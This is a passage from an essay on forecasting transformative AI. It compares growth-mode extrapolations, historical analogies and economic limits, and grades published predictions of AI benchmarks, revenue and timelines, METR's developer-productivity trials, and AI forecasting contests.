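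Hanson's dates vary a good deal. By comparison with hunting and farming, the next switch is already overdue. If industry instead lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of animal brains did before humans appeared, the switch comes around 2075 in the 2008 article and in 2162 by one of the earlier equations. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson used a different model, based on the supply of investment, and put the move to very fast growth about a century and a half away. He doesn't claim much certainty. In the abstract of the final version of his growth-modes paper, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days, and in *The great cycle rule* he argues only that it would be crazy to ignore patterns at the largest scale just because nobody can be sure of them.

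Davidson's version relies more on a feedback loop than on counting modes. As Karnofsky describes the loop in *A note on historical economic growth*, new ideas raise output, higher output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. The loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children. *Hyperbolic growth* lists successive doublings of world output. The doubling time falls from 1,000 years to 15 by 1975, but the next doubling took 20 years and the one after that was taking longer still. AI could restart the loop, because a richer economy can build more machine researchers even if its people don't have more children. Karnofsky reports that most standard growth models imply explosive growth if machines fully automate both research and production.

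This gives Davidson a mechanism, which Hanson's extrapolation from a pattern lacks. Karnofsky sees no very strong reason for growth modes to follow any particular pattern. But the long-run data can't do much to confirm the mechanism either. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* who had built a statistical model of long-run growth thought the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might give no more insight than verbal debate.

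### A hundred years in ten

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought ask readers to imagine that the last hundred years of progress had happened in ten. They argue that AI research labour could grow much faster than the number of human researchers ever has, perhaps fast enough to produce a century's worth of technology in a decade.

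In the exercise, technology advances at ten times its real speed from January 1925. Scientists discover nuclear fission in 1926, and the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima about eight months later. Herbert Hoover begins his presidency in March 1929 with the technology of 1966 and ends it with that of 2006.

The Hoover example is vivid, and it helps readers grasp scale because it compares the pace of technology with the length of a presidential term. World output that grows by 3% a year rises about 19-fold in a century, and the same rise in ten years requires growth of 34% a year. A reader who sees only "34% a year" has to work out that a five-year parliament would face fifty years of change. In experiments by Lammers and colleagues, people gave higher estimates of exponential growth when they worked through it in steps, and the compressed century may help in a similar way. An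 experimenter could test this by giving half the participants the growth rate and the other half the story, then asking everyone how quickly a regulator would need to act.

The exercise gives no reason to think the compression will happen. A vivid picture can make an outcome seem more likely than it is, as the memory of 1918 apparently did for officials in 1976. The exercise also speeds everything up by the same amount, although children would still take years to grow up and some medical trials would have to follow patients for a decade. Readers also know how the twentieth century turned out, while people living through a compressed one would not know how theirs would end.

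### Nuclear weapons

The comparison with nuclear weapons is mostly about danger. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) argues that AI and nuclear technology both have peaceful and military uses, and that both could cause irreversible harm that could cross borders. After 1945 nuclear weapons threatened civilisation, but most people's lives went on because governments limited the danger through deterrence and treaties. Makrehchi similarly expects AI to have ordinary effects that institutions can manage and a small chance of causing catastrophe.

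He also identifies the main weakness of the comparison. A bomb requires rare materials and complex facilities, whereas anyone can cheaply copy an AI model once its developer has released it. Treaties modeled on nuclear ones may therefore be too slow. The comparison works better for building the most advanced models because, as he notes, production remains concentrated in a few firms.

The nuclear record is also less reassuring than it looks. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year since 1945, the probability of getting through the 81 years to 2026 without one would be

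$$0.99^{81}\approx0.44$$

The world's survival so far is compatible with a risk that would reach 63% over a full century. A forecaster who is reassured by how governments managed nuclear weapons may be relying on luck.

The Franck Report had no earlier nuclear arms race to use as a model. It considered what physicists in other countries already knew and how long those countries would need to build a bomb. A forecaster can sensibly ask the same questions about AI without deciding whether AI is like a bomb.

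### When the technology can invent

Comparisons with steam and electricity leave out the possibility that an AI system could design a better one, which no steam engine could do. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, treats this possibility as the biggest disagreement between the two sides. The team expects AI to begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and thinks the resulting systems would make present estimates of AI's limits irrelevant. If AI replaces inventors as well as their tools, the slow spread of electric motors may be a poor guide to the pace of AI.

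Economists reply that research has slow steps as well as fast ones. If AI makes a share $s$ of the work $k$ times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

A ten-month project might involve six months of thinking and programming and four months of waiting for experiments. If AI did the thinking and programming 100 times as fast, the project would still take just over four months, or about 2.5 times as fast overall. An even faster AI would save almost no more time. The same can happen across an economy. Fisher and Severini cite work by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues on how slow innovation in one industry holds back others that depend on it.

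Ideas may also be getting harder to find. A 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which Fisher and Severini discuss, estimates that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years, so a society must increase its research effort by about 5.5% a year to keep making discoveries at the same rate. A single tenfold increase in effort would make up for 43 years of this decline, and perhaps fewer, because faster research would use up the easy ideas sooner. Kishtainy reports a related point by the economic historian Robert Gordon about innovations such as electric lighting and running water. These changed daily life greatly in the twentieth century, but a house can get them for the first time only once, and comparable innovations may be rarer now.

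These replies show that limits exist, but not that they are low. In the ten-month project, an AI that could replace some experiments with simulations, or run a laboratory through the night, would shorten the four months of waiting too. Hanson's argument in IEEE Spectrum also avoids part of the problem, because it doesn't depend on machines being cleverer than people. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and factories could produce machine workers much faster than parents can raise children. On his account, that alone could greatly accelerate growth.

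Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main obstacles to powerful AI are in institutions and the physical world, so better technical design can't overcome them. But they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on $s$, the share of research that AI can speed up. Researchers can try to measure $s$, though it may rise as AI improves.

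### Why a few transitions can't settle it

Steam power belongs to two reference classes, because it was a general-purpose technology that took generations to spread and also part of the switch to Hanson's industrial mode. The change was therefore gradual on the timescale of a spinner in Manchester and abrupt on that of a historian looking at two million years of output.

Suppose a forecaster wants to know the probability that AI will bring a large jump in the rate of growth. None of the general-purpose technologies of the last century, such as electricity and computers, produced anything like Hanson's jumps. Both of his new growth modes did, because that is how he identified them. If she takes these records at face value and puts a weight of $w$ on growth modes, then

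$$P(\text{jump})=w\times1+(1-w)\times0=w$$

Her forecast is just her opinion about which class AI belongs to. A more careful forecaster would replace the 1 and the 0 with less extreme numbers, but $w$ would still largely determine the forecast.

Even if she were certain that AI belongs with farming and industry, she would have only two speed-ups from which to predict a third. Written as powers of two, they are 8.1 and 5.9, with a mean of 7.0 and a standard deviation of 1.56. If speed-ups follow a normal distribution on this scale, the standard 90% prediction range for the next one is

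$$7.0\pm6.31\times1.56\times\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{2}}\approx7.0\pm12.1$$

where 6.31 is the multiplier for a sample of two. That corresponds to a next doubling time of anywhere from 14 minutes to 500 years. Nobody believes in an economy that doubles in 14 minutes, but the reason is what people know about building things, which has nothing to do with the two transitions.

The equation Hanson prefers gives three speed-ups of nearly the same size, which narrows the range to between five days and a month. But one of the three is the switch from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human population. These quantities are so different that the similarity between the speed-ups may be a coincidence.

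### A dispute about history or about AI?

Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about whether AI will transform society rest more on philosophical views of history than on technical facts. They say every forecaster has to answer three questions that science can't settle: whether a machine can be intelligent, how long a stretch of history to use, and whether innovation will outrun the obstacles to it.

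Their examples show how badly a favourite curve can mislead people on either side. In the early 1900s, the historian Henry Adams saw the steady doubling of coal output as part of a general law, and concluded that the pace of progress would become practically infinite by 2025. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a critic of such forecasts, modelled internet adoption with a curve that levels off and expected use to settle at around 72%, but about 92% of Americans now use the internet.

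If Fisher and Severini are right, people who agree about the technology should still disagree about its future, and technical news should do little to change their minds. A joint statement published by Asterisk in November 2025 gives some support to the first prediction. Its authors include Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. In July 2025, several of them spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

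They agreed that AI might outscore human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, yet be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They also agreed that "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply, would probably not arrive before 2029. They disagree wildly about the decades after that. Both sides expect AI's effects to be at least as important as the internet's, and think that saying more is as hard as predicting the internet's effects would have been in 1990.

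The second part of the test gives a mixed result. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough announced tomorrow should change anybody's view of their thesis, which is what Fisher and Severini would expect. But the three *AI 2027* authors changed their forecasts between April and November 2025 because of recent events and improvements to their model. Their median dates for strong AGI moved from 2028, 2031 and 2031 to 2030, 2035 and 2033. The work by Bloom and colleagues shows that Fisher and Severini's third question is also partly a matter of measurement. So history seems to explain much of why the two camps start so far apart, but evidence about AI could still bring them together.

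They have said what some of that evidence would be. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI within the next decade would mean their view had failed or was no longer useful. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan also said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special set-up in 2025 or 2026. In their original essay, he and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Makrehchi suggests watching whether AI systems materially improve their own training without human oversight, and whether labour markets and laws adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months.

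It will take longer to show that the fast view is wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the *AI 2027* authors, had a median date of 2030, so he presumably thought it slightly more likely than not, say 55%, that strong AGI would not have arrived by early 2029. The other side would put that close to 100%. Someone who begins undecided between the two views, and finds no strong AGI in early 2029, should then give the slow view a probability of

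$$\frac{0.5\times1}{0.5\times1+0.5\times0.55}\approx0.65$$

A later median, such as 2035, would make the change even smaller. The two groups said in their joint statement that they were working on measurements that could distinguish their futures sooner.

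## How forecasts of AI have compared with events

Nobody can yet score a forecast of a completed AI transformation, because no such transformation has happened. But since 2021 people have published precise forecasts of smaller things, such as AI test scores and company revenue, and many of the deadlines have passed.

### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, put up prize money for forecasts of AI scores on four benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. One was MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. The best system could then solve 7% of them. Forecasters on a platform called Hypermind expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 figure so high that he wasn't sure he would have allowed for it himself. A Google model scored 50.3% in June 2022, about three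 years ahead of the forecast.

The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of specialised knowledge, but they overestimated progress in making image-recognition systems resist deliberately misleading images. Hypermind's software may have made them look more confident than they were, because it limited the width of the ranges they could enter. One of them wrote in a comment on *AI forecasting one year in* that 50.3% would very likely have fallen above their 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt's impression after the first year was that AI experts were underestimating progress even more than the Hypermind forecasters, but after the second year he reported in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the experts had done fairly well.

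The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI, and others were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Four of the 38 were about AI tests, and on all four AI did better than the participants expected.

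| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no event, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, both much worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. But all four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so the forecasts are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

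The same people expected too much of green technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million, and the experts' was 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also cost much more than either group had predicted. So they did not underestimate technology in general. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

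### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected forecasts from 421 people. Many worked in AI, though few had done so for more than five years. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the survey's median forecasts with the results. The table adds the Hypermind forecast for MATH, three predictions from the scenario *AI 2027*, and one from a panel of experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly.

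| Quantity | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score, June 2022 | Hypermind forecasters | 13% | 50.3% | Too low |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 1.1 | 1.13 | Almost none |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
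| Cybench (computer-security contests), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | 85% | 74.5% | Too high |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | *AI 2027* | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too low |
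| Leading AI company worth $500 billion | *AI 2027* | June 2025 | October 2025 | Too early |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Expert panel | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 | Probably too low |

The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). METR measures the difficulty of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best AI system succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of up to 1.5 hours. Experts expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

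The panel also forecast when the figure would reach eight hours. The experts' median answer was 2030, the superforecasters' 2028 and the public's 2037. These dates are hard to reconcile with the same people's forecasts for 2026. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, and at that rate the figure would reach eight hours around September 2027. The public's forecast for 2026 implies around the end of 2027, ten years before the date they gave. They may have expected progress to slow sharply, but the mismatch also looks like the mistake people in laboratory experiments make with exponential growth.

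The experts had made a larger error a few months earlier. In late 2025 they predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. The leading models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five, so four more correct answers were enough to reach the score predicted for 2030.

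Benchmarks also limit how much a forecaster can underestimate progress. A forecast of 90% can be at most ten points too low, however much the technology improves. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI systems now take only months to saturate tests that researchers had meant to last for years.

### *AI 2027* against 2025 and 2026

*AI 2027* tells a story in which AI automates programming and then surpasses people at everything by the end of 2027. It includes many numbers, partly so that it could be checked later. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) grades the first part by estimating how quickly each quantity moved compared with the story. For example, progress that took twelve months instead of the story's six would count as a pace of 50%.

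Overall, they put the pace at about 65%. The story's last stage, from automated programming to superintelligence, begins in about January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those months would take

$$\frac{21}{0.65}\approx 32\text{ months}$$

and the last stage would begin around the end of 2027. Most of the predictions without numbers were on pace, including one that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations but prove unreliable and struggle to find many users. The authors had been wrong about how far ahead the leading company would be. They had expected a gap of three to nine months, and now think it is at most two.

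Averaging the individual predictions would also have been reasonable and gives 75%, but seven of the fifteen are about computing power, so the authors averaged by category. The length of coding tasks AI can do grew at 104% of the pace predicted in one run of their model, but at 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error.

In August 2026 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead raised the overall figure to roughly 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*. By then they had dropped some old predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, where the story had predicted much faster progress than occurred. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from these omissions. Their largest error was again about public concern, which had not risen at all in the survey they used. They also saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects and made computing power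 a national priority, as it does in the story in mid-2026. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders added that AI companies' revenue had moved further ahead of the story's predictions.

The authors never presented the story in *AI 2027* as their best guess about dates. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that its timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. By the time they published it, both men's medians for strong AGI were later than the story's date. So although events have moved more slowly than the scenario, that doesn't show they have moved more slowly than the authors expected.

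### Moving dates

At the end of 2024, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2031. By February 2026 they had moved the date to 2033, according to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*. In early September a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog reported a median of February 2033. AGI therefore seemed about as far away to the forecasters as it had more than a year earlier. Neither date has come, so the older forecast may still prove closer.

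Many forecasters revised their timelines in the same direction and then reversed the change. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks people who have published several forecasts. In 2025 only one of them moved their predicted date earlier, but everyone who made a change between January and April 2026 did. A forecaster who has accounted for all the available evidence should be as likely to revise in one direction as in the other. Long runs of revisions in one direction suggest that people were slow to take in new evidence, or that they were all reacting to the same few releases.

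Cotra's forecast of transformative AI, first published in 2020, is for a date too far ahead to check, but its assumptions are easier to test. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes a review by Scott Alexander, another author of *AI 2027*. He finds that Cotra was close on how much companies would spend on computing and how much computing power that would buy. But she assumed that better algorithms would make AI training 30% more efficient each year, and he puts the real figure at 200%. Over five years, 30% a year multiplies efficiency by about 3.7, and 200% a year multiplies it by 243. Cotra had said she was least certain about this assumption.

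### Capabilities and effects

Wise found that forecasts of a technology's effects were less accurate than forecasts of its capabilities. The AI Digest survey has both kinds. Dividing the change that the median forecaster expected by the change that occurred puts them on the same scale, where 1 is perfect:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\text{forecast}-\text{starting value}}{\text{outcome}-\text{starting value}}$$

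Measured from the best scores at the end of 2024, the ratio is about 0.95 for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 0.74 for OSWorld, 0.57 for Cybench and 1.8 for SWE-bench Verified. It is 0.44 for revenue and between 7 and 9 for public concern, depending on the starting figure. The forecasts of these last two, which are effects of AI, were the least accurate, and they erred in opposite directions.

Part of the revenue error came from the survey itself, which gave an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure would have given about $19 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion. But with the correct starting figure, the ratio would have been 0.53, about the same as for Cybench, so only public concern clearly stands out.

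Kokotajlo had written an earlier set of forecasts in 2021, covering the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by his collaborator Alexander, praises them highly but lists some mistakes. Kokotajlo was too cautious about one capability, expecting AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, when it did so in 2022. He also overestimated one effect of AI, expecting a rise in AI propaganda that never came.

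Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, made a similar mistake in 2016. He said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. AI has become good at finding many abnormalities, but hospitals still train and hire radiologists, who also talk to patients and other doctors and are legally responsible for their diagnoses.

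In February 2026 Nicholas Bloom and other economists published *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported that it had affected neither productivity nor employment over the previous three years. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%. Employees in a separate survey expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. In 2029 economists can check which group was closer, although they will have to estimate what employment would have been without AI.

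New graduates and others with up to a year's experience made up about 7% of new hires at 15 large technology companies, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. Experts in the institute's late-2025 survey expected the share to stay near 7% until 2040. Some blamed AI for the drop and others blamed the wider economy. Here too, a correct forecast of the percentage wouldn't show which explanation was right.

The evidence so far doesn't show that people consistently overestimate or underestimate AI's effects. Forecasters expected too little revenue and too much public alarm, and Hinton expected too much disruption to one profession. Since 2021, forecasters have underestimated AI's capabilities more often than they have overestimated them, though SWE-bench Verified is a clear exception. They have much less data on effects than on benchmarks. One reason, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster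 than our annual report can track*, is that real problems are more complex and varied than standardised test questions.

### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

In early 2025, METR ran a trial to measure how much AI tools helped programmers. The trial also incidentally tested whether people who use AI every day judge it better than people who only read about it. METR recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects they already knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, an editor with AI built in, and versions of Anthropic's Claude that were then among the best available.

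Before they started, the developers in METR's study expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. METR found that tasks actually took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) highlights this gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured.

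The developers' first estimate was wrong by 43 percentage points, and their second, after weeks of practice, was still wrong by 39. A likely reason they learned so little is that nobody does the same task twice. A developer who has just fixed a bug with AI can only guess how long it would have taken by hand. To measure the difference, METR had to randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI.

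METR had also asked outsiders for forecasts. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%. The developers' forecast was more accurate than either, presumably because they knew their own projects and could tell that AI would struggle with some of the work.

### The follow-up

METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the original developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but AI seems to have gone from slowing the ten original developers down to helping them.

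METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true gains are probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, at least for $50 an hour (the first trial had paid $150). Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Other developers ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while they waited, which made their time hard to record.

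Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI saves 4% of the time on 80 of them and half the time on the other 20, which the developer refuses to submit. The trial would then find a saving of 4%, when the true average is

$$0.8\times4+0.2\times50=13.2\%$$

METR believes developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but says its data are very weak evidence of how much more. It is redesigning the study, and may run shorter experiments with higher pay or give everyone fixed tasks.

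The developers' refusal to work without AI is good evidence that they have adopted it, but weaker evidence that it makes them faster, because the developers in 2025 also believed, wrongly, that AI was saving them time. These developers may also value AI for other reasons, such as finding the work less tiring.

However, the developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help most, even if they couldn't judge by how much. A later reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates a speed-up of 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest.

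### What users claim to see

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, published *Something Big Is Happening*, an essay that tens of millions of people saw on the social network X. He compared that month with February 2020, when most people had not yet realised what the coronavirus would do. He wrote that AI had taken over the technical part of his job, and that he could describe a piece of software, leave the computer for hours and come back to find it finished. He thought most people underestimated AI because they had only tried older or free versions. He predicted that what had happened to programmers would soon happen to lawyers, accountants and other office workers.

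Shumer was right that a person who had last used a free chatbot in 2024 was judging an obsolete product. METR's follow-up, published the same month, makes his account of programming more believable than it would have been a year earlier. But he didn't measure his own speed, and METR's first group of developers had been just as sincere when they misjudged theirs. He also sells AI products, so he benefits when people believe AI is important.

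Shumer used AI to write software and learned what it could do with code, which a computer can run and test within seconds. He learned much less about how quickly law firms would change, since that depends on clients, courts and insurers, so his forecast about other professions needed a different kind of evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow adoption, could accept everything he reported about his own work and still reject that forecast.

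Staff at AI companies report even larger gains than METR's volunteers. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* cites an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026 in which staff said that, on average, they coded four times as fast as they would without AI. METR's follow-up implies they would be only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic's staff may really have gained more, since they had better models and were more used to them, and METR thinks its own figures are too low. Kokotajlo estimates a speedup of 2 times and suspects that employees overestimate the benefit.

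*AI 2027* also overestimated how much AI was speeding up software work in early 2025. It was published before METR's first trial, a study of 16 developers, came out. The AI Futures Project, whose members followed AI full time, later acknowledged the overestimate and corrected its view after reading about the trial.

No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether using AI makes people better at forecasting it. Such an experiment would be easy to design. Researchers could give a random half of a panel a month with the best available model, ask everybody for forecasts a year ahead, and later compare the two groups' accuracy. In a related pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how their forecasts would change if AI achieved certain test results. The study measures which evidence people say would change their minds, but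 it can't show whether that evidence would make their forecasts more accurate.

In mid-2025 and again nine months later, in spring 2026, members of the institute's regular panel estimated how important AI would be by 2040. They used a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters changed their estimates most and ended up close to the experts. Members of the public hardly changed theirs, although they had lived through the same nine months of AI progress. Nobody will know until 2040 whether these changes made the forecasts more accurate.

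### Insiders and outsiders

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the 2022 tournament questions that now have answers, and both were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public. On average, the experts gave the actual results on the AI tests more than twice as much probability as the superforecasters did. Expertise therefore helped where it was relevant, but the results still badly surprised both groups.

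Staff of AI laboratories have not competed as a group in any of these tournaments, so the evidence about them comes mainly from public statements. The anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), has settled five well-known predictions and found that only the one about the mathematics olympiad came true. The four that failed were Hinton's and those by Dario Amodei of Anthropic on how much code AI would write by 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI on agents joining the workforce that year, and Elon Musk of xAI on AI becoming smarter than any human. *2025 in AI predictions* grades Musk's prediction "mostly false". It also includes a 60% forecast by Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI that one of the company's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics during 2025. None did, so the forecast's Brier score is 0.36.

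Websites like these collect the boldest statements, so they probably make insiders look worse than they are. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades a whole 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, and its results are more favorable. It finds three of his claims on track, one wrong and four still open. The annual State of AI Report, written by investors, has graded all 69 predictions it made between 2018 and 2025. It counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The investors chose both the questions and the grades, but they included their failures.

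In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the panel's experts expected much faster progress than the public did and slower progress than the heads of AI companies. On the measures available so far, events have often fallen between the experts' and the executives' forecasts. Benchmark results have mostly exceeded what the experts forecast, while several predictions that executives tied to specific dates were too early. Revenue is an exception, because even the enthusiasts who answered the AI Digest survey expected only about half of what the companies earned.

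Good forecasters make many of the same mistakes. Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421 people in that survey, yet she also expected revenue of only about $17 billion. In January 2026 she published predictions for the coming year, and by early March she already thought her prediction about the length of software tasks looked too conservative (*Hurtling through 2026*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

Accuracy on these short-term questions has so far given little indication of who is right about the long term. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

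### Forecasting without having lived

AI systems can now make forecasts themselves, which is another test of whether a forecaster needs experience of life. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* describes a disagreement about when AI would match the best human forecasters. The election analyst Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and Cowen expected one or two. Less than a year later, the institute concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) that AI probably had matched them, at least on the institute's own test. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, accused the institute of overselling an earlier survey on the subject.

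A contest with different questions gave a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by about 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system.

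In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster writes that he used to think AI would be held back because it lacks the sense of how things tend to go that people gain from experience. He now thinks this sense matters less than he had assumed. People often rely on it because proper research would take too long, whereas an AI system can work through election results in Amharic or check the Pope's travel plans in minutes. But AI systems have learned from an enormous amount of writing by people who did have experiences, so their success shows the value of other people's testimony as much as that of calculation.

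These contests mostly ask about ordinary events over the next few months, which have plenty of base rates. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. A conditional question asks, for example, how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Most forecasts of what AI will do to jobs or institutions are also conditional.

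## Whether unpredictability undermines probabilities

Transformative AI has few precedents, and in his 2023 essay on Marginal Revolution, Tyler Cowen concluded that nobody should claim to foresee where it will lead. His argument is roughly this:

1. Almost every American now alive has known only a world of American dominance and no truly radical technological change.
2. AI is ending that period, and nobody can choose to stay in it.
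3. Nobody at the start of printing or of the fossil-fuel era had much idea of what would follow. People are still bad at predicting the medium- and long-term results of such changes.
4. So every specific scenario for AI is unlikely, including one in which it kills everyone. The right attitude is "radical agnosticism".
5. AI offers immense benefits, and if America waits, China may build it first. So "we should take the plunge".

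Cowen doesn't oppose AI safety work, and has funded some. He also gives a reason to distrust pessimists in particular. He thinks people who argue about the future for long enough become gloomy, because it takes far more words to describe a complicated world that holds together than to describe destruction, which takes one ("boom!").

The third step is only slightly exaggerated. An archbishop in Mainz foresaw some of the trouble printing would cause, but few others did. The fourth step has a bigger problem, because many different scenarios end in extinction. Suppose that 1,000 detailed stories about AI each have a 0.1% chance of coming true, and that everyone dies in 200 of them. Each story is very unlikely, but the chance of extinction is 20%. Similarly, when Kasparov plays a club player, the winner is much easier to predict than the moves.

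### The safe uncertainty fallacy

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander reduced Cowen's argument to the claim that nobody has any idea what will happen, so it will be fine. He tried three ways of improving the argument and tested them on the hypothetical case of a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

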